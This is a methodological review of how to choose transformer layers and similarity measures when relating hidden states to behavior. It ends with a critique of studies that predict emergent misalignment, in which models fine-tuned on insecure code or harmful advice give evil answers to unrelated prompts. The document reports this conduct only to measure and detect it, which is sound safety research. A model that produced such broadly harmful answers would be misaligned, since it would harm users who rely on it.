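D = average over pairs i < j of [ 1 − cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) ]

Dispersion is 1 minus the average cosine of random pairs. That average is the usual measure of anisotropy, so the layer with the highest dispersion is the least anisotropic. The idea of choosing layers this way came from a link between dispersion and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Among 100,000 passages of 512 tokens, those with lower perplexity had more dispersed final hidden states. In Llama-3.2-1B, this association was absent in early layers and grew stronger with depth.

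They applied the measure to kNN-LM, a method that improves next-token predictions by looking up stored contexts with similar hidden states. The choice was only between two points inside the final layer of four GPT-2 models, after attention or after the feed-forward network. They measured dispersion on 10, 50 or 100 passages, ten times for each sample size.

| Model | Dispersion after attention | Dispersion after feed-forward |
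|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT2 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The values are for 100 passages. Dispersion favored the attention output in every model, and ten passages were enough to get the same order. This agrees with other researchers' earlier finding that the attention output often gives kNN-LM lower perplexity. But this is a weak test of the rule, because it made the same binary choice in four closely related models. It provides little evidence about how well the rule would choose among 32 layers to predict misaligned answers.

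Dispersion also stops being useful for choosing a layer after mean-centering. If the centered vectors have equal length, their average cosine is always −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of texts, so the dispersion of 100 texts is about 1.01 in every layer. An analyst who plans to center would have to measure dispersion on the raw hidden states, and would then be choosing the layer by a property that centering removes.

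Wang, Cao and colleagues ran a broader comparison. For each rule, they trained a classifier on the selected layer's hidden state at the last answer token, using five question-answering datasets. Four of the rules need no labels:

- RankMe selects the layer whose vectors spread most evenly over many directions.
- Curvature selects the layer where the path from token to token turns least.
- Maximum intrinsic dimension selects the layer whose vectors need the most coordinates to describe their arrangement, estimated from each vector's distances to its two nearest neighbors.
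- First effective peak selects the first layer where intrinsic dimension peaks, skipping a peak if the dimension then climbs steadily to a higher value within the next seven layers.

| Rule | Labels needed | Llama-3.1-8B, average AUROC | Mistral-7B, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | No | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| Curvature | No | 0.697 | 0.847 |
| Maximum intrinsic dimension | No | 0.684 | 0.807 |
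| First effective peak | No | 0.725 | 0.853 |
| Lowest validation loss | Yes | 0.725 | 0.846 |

Choosing the layer at the first effective peak in intrinsic dimension worked as well as a rule that uses labels. It also had the highest average scores on two summarization datasets, 0.608 and 0.771. Wang, Cao and colleagues' explanation is that intrinsic dimension often peaks again near the output, where information about individual words returns, so choosing the overall maximum can select a layer that is too late.

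They devised this rule after seeing how intrinsic dimension varied across layers in these experiments, so its lead may shrink on new tasks. Curvature shows that a statistic can follow the overall rise and fall of performance across layers and still point to the wrong layer. Skean and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M, but as a selection rule it was well behind the best in Llama and ranked sixth of seven on Llama's summarization tasks.

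### A separate labeled task

A more direct approach is to pick the layer whose hidden states best distinguish examples of a relevant concept, using labeled data that isn't part of the final test. For example, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scored all 32 layers by cross-validation on the training set and took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. Because this selection used only training data, it couldn't bias the results on the evaluation sets.

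Wu and Shi combined this rule with a band of layers. They described each of 70 everyday events in four short texts that differed only in the stated motive, and trained a probe for each motive. A layer qualified if the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.8 on events it hadn't seen and if adding an irrelevant sentence to the whistleblower scenario barely changed the probe's reading. For the motive of wanting to harm a colleague, a sentence denying the motive also had to give a low reading.

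They chose the layers in a pilot study, registered them, and averaged the readings over all the layers that qualified. All of these layers qualified again in the main study. The extra checks used readings from the scenario itself, but not the result being tested, which was the difference between those readings and the model's ratings. The rule can also show that no layer is suitable. In the version of Gemma without instruction tuning, only two layers qualified for each of two motives, and none qualified for the other two motives.

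The context-confusion study by Bakman and colleagues shows how this rule can turn into tuning. They fine-tuned four models on answers appropriate in their context, such as advice to researchers to keep their raw data. The models then gave similar advice where it was harmful, for example about app users' private data. The rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

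To find the responsible layer, they averaged the fine-tuned model's hidden states over each response and subtracted the mean for aligned responses from the mean for misaligned ones. They used the evaluation set to measure how well the resulting direction separated the two groups at each layer. According to an appendix, they then tested the layers with the highest AUROC by adding the direction to the original model's hidden states, and kept the layer where this steering worked best.

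The first step would be outcome-blind for a later study that predicts behavior on different prompts. But the second step was tuned, because it chose the layer by the size of the effect that the steering experiment then reported. Bakman and colleagues compared the steering results with those of a random vector, which is a fair comparison only if the random vector goes through the same search over layers and steering strengths.

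Even when the labeled data is separate, the chosen layer may suit only one way of reading the hidden states. A layer that works for response averages may not work for the last prompt token. The labeled set may also be too small. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, fixed its choice of layers on a validation set before the final test. In one case, 3,491 of 10,000 resamples of the validation data contained only one of the two classes. That is about what one would expect if there were ten units to resample and only one belonged to the rarer class, and a single example is a poor basis for ranking layers.

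### Interventions and the limits of cosine

An analyst can also change or remove each layer in turn and choose the one where this affects behavior most. This provides causal evidence, but it is slow. It also uses behavior to choose the layer, so the analyst needs to measure the final correlation on different prompts.

Cosine similarity looks like a cheap substitute. If a layer's output points in almost the same direction as its input, the layer seems to have done little. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, tested this assumption. They defined a layer's cosine score as

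score(ℓ) = the average, over all tokens, of 1 − cos( input to layer ℓ, output of layer ℓ )

and compared it with the loss of accuracy after removing the layer.

They first proved that the score can fail completely. For any set of distinct inputs and any small positive number ε, there is a transformer that answers every input correctly and has one layer with a score of exactly ε, lower than any other layer's, yet removing that layer makes every answer wrong.

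The proof relies on later layers amplifying a small change. Suppose a layer receives (100, 0) and adds (0, 1). The cosine between its input and output is 0.99995. If a later layer multiplies the second coordinate by 200, the result is (100, 200) with the first layer in place and (100, 0) without it, and the cosine between these two results is 0.45. Other layers can get high scores by making large changes to coordinates that don't affect the answer.

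Real models show a milder form of this. In OLMo, layer 16 had a low cosine score, but removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. Across the 28 middle layers of each of three models, the correlation between cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Cosine gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. That figure overstates the problem, because most methods would miss many exact ranks and a random order of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4% of the time. Cosine made substantial errors, by the study's own standard, in 53.6% of cases.

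High similarity between neighboring layers doesn't show that the later layer is unimportant. Likewise, two prompts can have very similar hidden states, such as (100, 0) and (100, 1), and still produce different answers, because later layers can amplify the small difference.

Hinostroza and colleagues also found that a layer's importance depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo cut accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and by about 1% on a set of coding problems. A layer chosen by intervening on one behavior may therefore be the wrong one for another. Interventions also take longer to compute. Choosing which quarter of Llama-3-8B to remove took an average of 4.6 hours using accuracy, compared with less than nine minutes using cosine similarity.

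Even a perfect measure of layer importance wouldn't determine which layer's hidden states to read. Removing a layer shows what that layer contributes, but the residual stream after it also contains the output of all earlier layers. Information that layer 16 adds may still be present at layer 25, and the layers in between may have made it easier to detect with cosine similarity. Removal can also exaggerate a layer's importance, because the next layer receives an input unlike any it received in training.

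Reading hidden states and intervening on them can give different results, even in the same layer. At layer 30, Wu and Shi moved Gemma's hidden states along the direction their probe used to detect intent to harm. Gemma's ratings hardly changed until the shift was so large that the model stopped answering with a number. Moving the hidden states along the difference between two groups' means did change the ratings.

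### The best correlation with the outcome

The last rule is to compute the correlation with behavior at every layer and report the highest. Kwon and colleagues did this, as did Li and colleagues in their emergent misalignment study, which also reported the full sweep. This suits exploratory work, but the result then needs either a test on new data or a correction for the search across layers. The chosen layer may also be unstable. If layers 14 to 22 have similar correlations, changing a few prompts could move the peak from one end of that range to the other.

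### Numbering, normalization and depth

"Layer 16" can refer to different hidden states. Hugging Face's list of hidden states starts with the embeddings as entry 0, so entry 16 is the output of the sixteenth layer. But the model's code numbers layers from 0, so its layer 16 is the seventeenth layer, whose output is entry 17. The dispersion study mentions layer 17 of Llama-3.2-1B, which has only 16 layers, so its numbering most likely starts with the embeddings as layer 1.

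Being off by one layer is often harmless, but not where the hidden states change suddenly, such as where massive activations appear or disappear. The position inside the layer also matters, as the dispersion figures for GPT-2 show. A description such as "the output of the sixteenth layer, after the feed-forward network, entry 16 in the Hugging Face list" is awkward but unambiguous.

If every prompt ends with the same template token, the embeddings at that position are identical in most recent models, so every cosine is 1 and a correlation with behavior is undefined. Embeddings averaged over the prompt's tokens are a useful baseline, because they reflect which words the prompt contains but not their order or context. If they predict behavior as well as the best layer does, the study has no evidence that the model's processing improves the prediction.

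The last entry in a model's list of hidden states may include the final normalization. This step rescales the whole vector, which doesn't affect cosine similarity, but it also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which can change it. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) become (3, 0.4) and (4, 0.3), and their cosine rises from 0.96 to 0.998. A jump at the end of a layer-by-layer curve may therefore come entirely from normalization. The analyst can use the last layer's output before normalization or omit that point.

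Researchers usually compare models of different depth by relative depth, but they define it in different ways. *Where meaning lives* (2026) divides the layer number by L, while *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) numbers the layers from 0 to L − 1 and divides by L − 1. Layers at the same relative depth also don't necessarily serve the same function, as the varying best layers in the hallucination study show. A model with 48 layers has more chances to produce a high peak than one with 28, but sampling both at the same 20 relative depths removes that advantage.

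*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* also summarizes each curve by its center of mass, the average layer number weighted by accuracy. The center of mass uses every layer, so it is more stable than the position of the peak, but it is insensitive. For a 32-layer model with an accuracy of 0.5 in the first half and 0.8 in the second, it is at a relative depth of 0.56, barely above the 0.50 of a flat curve. It doesn't suit correlations that change sign, because positive and negative weights could cancel out.

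### What to show

The most informative figure plots the correlation with behavior at every layer, with an uncertainty interval at each point, so readers can see whether the result holds across a wide range of layers or only at an isolated peak. It also marks the chosen layer or band, and the caption should state the selection rule and whether it used the behavior scores. *Where meaning lives* plots how far each layer falls below the best one and marks the best with a dot, which makes broad plateaus easy to spot when there are many models.

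The intervals should reflect the main source of uncertainty. When Wu and Shi resampled their simulated respondents, the intervals extended only 0.01 to 0.02 in either direction. When they resampled the 70 events behind their probes and refitted everything, one difference of −0.05 had an interval from −0.21 to 0.13. In a study like Kwon and colleagues', the equivalent is to resample the instructions rather than the answers to each one. Using the same resamples at every layer also lets one compute an interval for the difference between two layers.

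Resampling can introduce errors. One of Wu and Shi's estimates, −0.12, lies at the lower end of its interval (−0.12 to 0.06), which suggests that refitting on resampled events shifted the results. In an all-pairs design, a resample can contain the same item twice, and the two copies have a similarity of 1 both inside the model and in its behavior. Such pairs inflate the correlation unless the analyst excludes them.

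Intervals computed at each layer also don't account for choosing the layer where the curve is highest. *PRISM* says this alongside its layer results and adds that the curves don't measure the effect of an intervention.

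## How the choices changed one study of word associations

Most studies report results for only one combination of choices, so readers can't tell how the results would differ under another. Schiekiera and colleagues kept the models, words and behavioral data the same and compared results across every layer, four ways of extracting a word's hidden state, and both raw and centered vectors. One finding held under all these settings, but the size of the effects and the layer that agreed best with the behavioral data varied.

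### The two tasks

The study used 5,000 frequent English nouns, each appearing in at least 50 sentences in C4, a large collection of web text. Eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and 28 to 42 layers did two tasks.

In the forced-choice task, the model saw a cue noun and picked the two most related nouns from a list of 16 candidates. For each cue, the researchers divided the other 4,999 nouns into 313 lists, so every noun was a candidate exactly once. This took 5,000 × 313 × 8 = 12.5 million trials. In the free-association task, the model saw only the cue and produced five words. With 126 runs per cue, this added about 5 million trials. The tasks yield almost the same number of responses per cue (626 and 630 if all are valid), so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference between their results.

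To compare cues, the researchers counted how often each one drew each response. They then reweighted the counts with positive pointwise mutual information:

PPMI(i, j) = max( 0, log [ P(i, j) / ( P(i) P(j) ) ] )

P(i, j) is the share of all responses in which cue i drew response j, and P(i) and P(j) are the overall shares of cue i and response j. The formula reduces the weight of words that a model gives for almost any cue. The behavioral similarity of two cues is the cosine between their rows of reweighted counts.

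### Four ways to extract a noun's hidden state

| Extraction | Text in which the model reads the noun |
|---|---|
| Averaged | 50 web sentences, with the hidden states averaged |
| Meaning | "What is the meaning of the word …?" |
| Task (forced choice) | The forced-choice instructions, without the candidates |
| Task (free association) | The free-association instructions |

All four use the hidden state at the noun. Each of the three prompts has the same text before every noun, so any difference between two nouns' hidden states comes from the nouns. With web sentences, part of the difference comes from the different text before each noun.

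### Where agreement peaks

For each layer, the researchers centered the vectors on the mean of all 5,000 nouns and used RSA to compare hidden-state similarity with behavior. Agreement with forced-choice behavior peaked at about 30% of the model's depth on average with the three prompts, and at about 72% with averaged sentences. In a 32-layer model, these depths correspond to layers 10 and 23.

Researchers therefore have to choose the layer and the context together. In the early and middle layers, the average correlation was 0.47 with the prompts and 0.31 with averaged sentences. A researcher who found that layer 10 works best with the prompts, and then used it for averaged sentences, would underestimate the agreement.

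Schiekiera and colleagues argue that averaging over many sentences mixes a word's senses and topics, which dilutes the signal from the word itself, whereas the prompts make the word the focus. In support, they note that the layer-by-layer curves for different comparisons had similar shapes under the prompts (average correlation 0.85) but much less similar ones under averaging (0.37).

The study also compared the hidden states with three references that don't use the model's behavior: FastText's fixed vectors, one per word; BERT's last-layer hidden states; and a cross-model consensus, which is the average hidden-state similarity in the other seven models.

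| Reference | Mean correlation, averaged sentences | Mean correlation, three prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.35 | 0.43 to 0.46 |
| Free association | 0.14 | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| FastText | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| BERT | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Cross-model consensus | 0.57 | 0.79 to 0.80 |

Averaging lowered agreement with every reference, not just behavior, which fits the dilution account. But dilution explains the lower agreement more easily than the late peak. The peak may come late because later layers are better at separating a word's meaning from its surroundings, which the prompts make unnecessary, but these correlations can't establish that.

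*Where meaning lives*, the source of the study's 50-sentence method and meaning prompt, suggests that averaging doesn't destroy information about the word. The paper used linear probes on ten models to predict 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or emotionally positive people find them, and scored each probe by how much better it predicted the real values than shuffled ones. Averaged sentences consistently scored higher than the meaning prompt, the opposite of the order in the table. The targets and most of the models differ, but the two studies could also disagree because a probe, unlike cosine similarity, can learn to ignore variation caused by the sentences.

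Massive activations at the first position could also contribute, since Sun and colleagues found them in nearly all the models they tested. If a model adds no start-of-text token and a noun opens one of its 50 sentences, that sentence could dominate the noun's average. With the LLaMA2-7B lengths used earlier, it would contribute 3,040/50, or about 61, while the other 49 sentences together would contribute at most about 20. Centering would not fix this, because some nouns open more sentences than others. Schiekiera and colleagues don't report testing this, which they could do by dropping the sentences that start with the noun. Massive activations are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since they usually last until the final few layers and would push the peak beyond 72%.

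### A peak that only one model could have

An appendix to the study puts the late peak at layer 42 instead. Of the eight models, only Gemma-2-9b has 42 layers. That number comes from averaging the models' curves by layer number, so the last point on the average curve comes from Gemma-2-9b alone.

Such a curve can rise even if no model's agreement does. Qwen2.5-7B has the fewest layers, 28, and the weakest agreement under averaging, a mean correlation of 0.08. The mean for all eight models is 0.35, so the other seven average about (8 × 0.35 − 0.08)/7 = 0.39. Even if each model's correlation were constant across its layers, the average curve would rise from 0.35 to 0.39 after layer 28, where Qwen drops out. Averaging by relative depth avoids this, so the 72% figure is the better summary.

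### What centering changed

The study's second analysis used regression to predict the hidden-state similarity of two nouns. The baseline regression used FastText, BERT and the cross-model consensus as predictors, and the full regression added similarity in the two behavioral tasks. The researchers tested both on nouns they had not used for fitting and reported R², the share of the variance in hidden-state similarity that the predictors explain.

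The full version of the regression reached an average R² of 0.587 with centered hidden states and 0.503 with raw ones. Centering changes the quantity that the regression predicts, so these values don't show that it made the same prediction more accurate. The more useful comparison is how much forced-choice behavior added to the baseline.

| Model | Gain in R² from forced choice, raw | Gain in R² from forced choice, centered |
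|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.001 | 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| rnj-1 | 0.004 | 0.026 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Falcon3-10B | 0.001 | 0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| phi-4 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Average | 0.004 | 0.022 |

Centering made the average gain more than five times as large, but its effect varied by model. Gemma's gain went from negligible to the largest of any model, while the gains for Mistral-Nemo and phi-4 shrank. A researcher who had studied only Mistral-Nemo would have concluded that centering hides the contribution of behavior. The gain from free association was 0.002 with centering and about zero without it.

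Part of the fivefold difference comes from how the researchers summarized the layers. Averaged over all layers, adding both behavioral measures raises R² by about 0.010 with raw vectors and 0.018 with centered ones (from 0.569 to 0.587), so centering less than doubles the gain. The 0.022 gain from forced choice alone must come from a different kind of average, because adding both measures can't normally help less than adding one of them. In the raw analysis, the gains in the table closely match the differences at each model's best layer. Gemma's R² at its best layer is the same to two decimals with and without behavior, although its average over layers rises by about 0.015.

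Centering also changed which extraction seemed most predictable. With raw vectors, the full regression had an average R² of 0.59 for averaged sentences and between 0.43 and 0.49 for the prompts. With centered vectors, the highest R² was 0.844, for Llama with the meaning prompt. Without centering, the best layer for that model and prompt reached only 0.67.

### Why forced choice beats free association

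Forced-choice behavior matched the hidden states better than free association did under all four extractions, and it added more to the regression in all eight models, with and without centering. It also did better in 20 of 21 noun categories and tied in the other, quantities. The gap was largest for abstract categories (0.32 for cognition) and smallest for concrete ones such as food (0.10).

This result therefore holds across the choices about hidden states, but it may reflect the tasks more than the models. In free association, each cue drew only about 22 different words on average, from an open vocabulary of thousands. Many pairs of cues share no responses, so their similarity is zero and the measure can't rank them. Forced choice makes the model compare each cue with every other noun, which produces a much denser table.

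The nearest-neighbor results fit this account. When the researchers compared each noun's five closest neighbors in behavior with its five closest in the hidden states, the overlap was 0.20 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association. Free association identifies closely related nouns almost as well as forced choice, but does worse when the comparison includes weakly related ones. Reweighting and compressing the free-association counts also improved their agreement with the hidden states, whereas the agreement for forced choice barely changed. The gap between the two tasks therefore depends partly on how the analyst processes the behavioral data.

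### Safeguards against leakage

Schiekiera and colleagues split the nouns into 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing before forming pairs. If they had split the pairs instead, the same noun could have appeared in both sets, and a regression could have learned something specific to that noun rather than a general relationship. They also computed the centering mean from the training nouns only. They used raw counts for the behavioral predictors because PPMI depends on totals that would have included the test nouns.

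These precautions probably made little difference here. A regression with five predictors has little capacity to memorize individual nouns, and leaving out 1,000 of the 5,000 nouns barely changes the mean. The precautions matter much more in a study with 18 prompts or a flexible classifier, and they take almost no extra work. They don't, however, make the 499,500 test pairs independent.

The cross-model consensus is the most informative safeguard because, without it, the correlation of 0.43 between forced choice and hidden states could mean only that both reflect ordinary facts about English nouns. The consensus correlates with the hidden states at 0.74, and the baseline that includes it accounts for most of the regression's success.

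The researchers interpret the gain beyond this baseline as structure specific to each model. That conclusion is less secure, because the consensus averages all layers of the other models while the regression predicts one layer at a time. Forced-choice answers could reflect something that the middle layers of every model share and that averaging across layers obscures. Building the consensus from layers at a similar depth would help test this, as would replacing the model's own forced-choice answers with another model's. If the other model's answers predicted the layer equally well, the gain would not be model-specific.

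### Predicting in the opposite direction

The regression predicts hidden states from behavior, which the researchers intended as a way to recover the internal structure of models whose hidden states aren't public. Most safety applications instead need to predict behavior from hidden states.

An RSA correlation is the same in both directions, so the average of 0.43 means that hidden-state similarity alone explains about 18% of the variance in forced-choice similarity. The gain over a baseline generally depends on the direction, but we can estimate an upper limit. The baseline leaves 1 − 0.569 = 0.431 of the variance in hidden-state similarity unexplained, and behavior explains 0.018/0.431, or about 4%, of that remainder. In an ordinary linear regression, this fraction is the same if the two variables swap places. Hidden-state similarity would therefore explain about 4% of the variance in forced-choice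 behavior that the baseline doesn't explain, which would raise R² by at most about 0.04.

This estimate is rough because it combines averages over many models and layers and treats the two behavioral measures as one. It also applies only to a researcher who already has the consensus of seven other models. But it suggests that a model's own hidden states add little to predictions of its word choices once the researcher knows the structure it shares with other models.

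## Judging studies that predict behavior after fine-tuning

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data also behaves harmfully on unrelated questions.

Several groups have since tried to predict such side effects from hidden states, and many of their headline correlations are between about 0.7 and 0.9. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the studies predict different things, average over different amounts of data and choose layers differently.

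### What Li and colleagues measured

Li and colleagues sampled 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They kept the 822 for which a small Qwen model, instructed to be evil, gave an answer that scored above 50 out of 100 for evilness. They then fine-tuned six models on one or more of four datasets, for 12 combinations in all, and had GPT-5.4 grade one answer per prompt.

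A prompt's distance from the fine-tuning centroid, measured in the original model, had an average Spearman correlation of −0.73 with evilness after fine-tuning and −0.07 with evilness before. The Pearson correlations were −0.72 and −0.10. The 12 combinations share four datasets and the same 822 prompts, so they are not independent tests.

This distance doesn't depend on the answers in the fine-tuning data, because it is computed from the hidden state at the last prompt token, which comes before the answer. A dataset with the same medical questions but good answers would produce the same distances. Yet the answers determine whether misalignment appears. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on incorrect answers, but not when fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions. Distance can therefore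 help predict which prompts a harmful dataset will affect most, but not whether a dataset is harmful.

### What binning does to a correlation

Li and colleagues computed their correlations over bins of at most 20 prompts at similar distances, rather than over single prompts. With 822 prompts, this makes at least 42 bins.

To see how much this matters, suppose that evilness is a linear function of distance plus noise, with the same amount of noise for every prompt. Prompts in the same bin have nearly the same distance, so averaging k of them preserves the trend but divides the variance of the noise by k. If r is the correlation for single prompts and R the correlation for bins, then

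R² / (1 − R²) = k · r² / (1 − r²)

For R = 0.718, the left side is 0.516/0.484 = 1.06. Dividing by 20 gives 0.053, so r² is 0.053/1.053 = 0.05 and r is about 0.22. The table shows what other bin sizes would give for the same data.

| Prompts per bin | Expected correlation (ignoring the sign) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.46 |
| 20 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.92 |

A correlation of 0.22 means that distance explains about 5% of the variance in evilness between single prompts. If a safety team tested only the 20% of prompts closest to the training data, the model's answers would be about 0.3 standard deviations more evil than average. Distance is therefore useful for choosing which prompts to test first, but it poorly predicts how evil the answer to any one prompt will be.

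Some of the noise comes from the judge. On 200 responses, GPT-5.4's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with human scores (0.60 by Spearman), and the average correlation in a check with two other language models was 0.62. If judges' errors are independent and similar in size, a correlation of 0.62 between two judges implies that removing the errors would raise r from 0.22 to just under 0.3. Li and colleagues graded only one answer per prompt, so grading several would probably raise r further.

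Binning is legitimate for testing whether average evilness falls with distance, but the binned figure does not measure how well distance predicts individual answers.

| Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| −0.73, binned, after fine-tuning | Do groups of prompts closer to the training data get more evil answers on average? |
| −0.07, binned, before fine-tuning | Does the original model already show this pattern? |
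| About −0.22, estimated for single prompts | How well does distance predict the evilness of one answer? |
| −0.23 to +0.07, binned, within one question | Does distance predict how rewording a question changes the answer? |

### The layer, the metric and the prompts

The correlation of −0.73 is an average over the best layer in each setting. Choosing the best layer probably made it somewhat stronger but didn't create the effect. With 42 bins, correlations between unrelated quantities have a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the most negative of 64 independent tries would be about −0.37 on average, and chance alone is very unlikely to produce −0.73. The layer sweep also shows the relationship at many layers in each setting.

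The changes of layer between analyses are harder to justify. For Gemma-3 fine-tuned on insecure code, Li and colleagues used layer 39 to compare fine-tuning with evil prompting, and layer 20 to test reworded questions. For Qwen3.5-27B they used layers 38 and 33. In Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on medical advice, they measured how much rewording changed the hidden states at layer 22, then tested whether those changes predicted evilness at layer 33. They give no reason for these differences, so readers can't tell whether a weak result at one layer would also be weak at another.

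Their appendix covers the other choices more systematically, with results for the last prompt token and the average over response tokens, for cosine and Euclidean distance, and for the 822 selected prompts and all 2,000. The results on all 2,000 matter because the 822 were selected using evilness scores, though from a different model. For four models fine-tuned on insecure code, the average correlation on all 2,000 prompts was −0.75, so the selection didn't produce the effect.

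The only reported reversal is the one described earlier, for Euclidean distance in Gemma-3 fine-tuned on insecure code. The same model fine-tuned on medical advice kept the expected sign, but this isn't independent support for the cosine result. Gemma-3's hidden states point in nearly the same direction, so Euclidean distance is roughly the difference in length between a prompt's vector and the centroid. Longer vectors were farther from the code centroid (a rank correlation of 0.99) and closer to the medical one (−0.89), presumably because the medical centroid is longer. In both cases, prompts with longer vectors tended to get more evil answers. Euclidean distance therefore mostly measured vector length in both settings and happened to give the expected sign in one of them.

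Li and colleagues' results support closeness to the training data as a predictor, but they didn't test mean-centered cosine, so it remains open whether direction from the average prompt also matters. They also didn't compare hidden-state distance with distance in a text-embedding model, so it is unclear whether the original model's hidden states contain anything useful beyond the prompt's topic and format.

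### Open-ended prompts and evil prompting

How open-ended the prompts were is a plausible alternative explanation in the eight settings that used medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. Li and colleagues could have tested this by correlating distance with evilness among equally open-ended prompts, but report no such analysis. The four insecure-code settings provide cleaner evidence.

The comparison with the original models is also weak, because a model that seldom gives evil answers provides little evidence about which prompts would allow them. A better control is a model that gives evil answers for another reason. Li and colleagues ran two such tests on the unfiltered prompts, one instructing the original model to be evil and the other showing it eight examples of evil answers.

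| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil instruction | Evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | +0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | +0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | +0.693 | +0.720 |
| Average | −0.745 | −0.082 | +0.429 |

They conclude that evil prompting shows no distance trend and that emergent misalignment therefore differs from adopting an evil persona. However, the average of −0.08 for evil instructions combines two strong trends in opposite directions. In Olmo, distance from the code dataset predicted evil answers as well under an evil instruction as it did after fine-tuning on that dataset. The correlation after fine-tuning could therefore partly reflect which prompts Olmo answers in an evil way, whatever the cause. For the two Qwen models and Gemma, fine-tuning and prompting clearly differ.

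The best evidence that the training data itself matters comes from experiments that change it. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in a different format but kept their content, for example by turning medical advice into code that returns the same advice. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. The result fits the distance account, because code is farther from ordinary chat prompts than advice is. But a model trained on code may also learn to limit its bad behavior to code, regardless of the distance between the prompts.

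### When plain distance fails

A useful predictor should also work when someone rewords a question. In the random-token test described earlier, Li and colleagues made 200 versions of each of the eight questions, and ran a similar test with 100 paraphrases. They sampled 30 answers per version, sorted the versions into 20 bins by distance, and calculated a separate correlation for each question.

| Model and training data | Change | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
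|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Random tokens | −0.06 | +0.34 | +0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.24 | +0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, code | Random tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, code | Random tokens | −0.12 | +0.69 | +0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, code | Paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.33 |

Distance should correlate negatively with evilness, and the two directions should correlate positively. Distance failed to predict evilness even though, in the four models where this was measured, evilness varied by 52 to 74 points between versions of the same question with different random tokens. The correlations were also computed on binned data, so single versions would probably be even harder to predict.

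The fitted direction came from ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. If xᵢ is the original model's hidden state for prompt i, averaged over the response, μ is the training centroid and yᵢ is the fine-tuned model's evilness score, the method finds the vector v that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ [ v · (xᵢ − μ) − yᵢ ]² + α‖v‖²

It then scores a new prompt by v · (x − μ). Cross-validation sets α, the strength of the penalty.

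The fitted direction did better than distance in all six tests, on questions that were not among the 822 prompts used to fit it. But fitting it requires hundreds of evilness scores from the fine-tuned model, which distance does not. A developer can therefore use it to predict how that model will answer new prompts, but only after training.

The regression also conflicts with the distance account, although Li and colleagues present it as an extension. It has no intercept, so it predicts zero evilness at the training centroid. If closeness to the training data drives evilness, the prediction should be highest there.

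### Predicting single prompts

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a similar predictor and tested it on single questions. They projected each question's hidden state onto 150 random directions, squared the results, and used lasso regression (which drops unhelpful inputs) to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be. They report results for the last layer of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models.

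Hidden states from the model just before fine-tuning gave a cross-validated R² between 0.22 and 0.52 in six tests. This is equivalent to single-question correlations of about 0.47 to 0.72, well above the estimated correlation of 0.22 for plain distance. Shuffling the scores 200 times never produced an equally good result.

The comparison still favors the regression because it learned from the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, and because each score was an average over 50 or 100 answers, which removes most of the random variation between answers. The regression may also work partly by detecting questions that are risky for any model. Hidden states from the pretrained model, before any instruction tuning, predicted the scores about equally well (R² between 0.27 and 0.48). The pretrained and fine-tuned models' harmlessness scores were correlated at about 0.3 on the two larger question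 sets.

### Persona vectors and persona features

A persona vector is a direction in hidden-state space that corresponds to a trait such as evil. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced a method for extracting these vectors in *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to Li and colleagues, the paper subtracted a model's hidden states under a kind system prompt from those under an evil one, and found that narrow fine-tuning shifts models along such directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors at a series of pretraining checkpoints and used them to steer later versions of the model. Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished model, so the directions seem stable enough to extract before fine-tuning.

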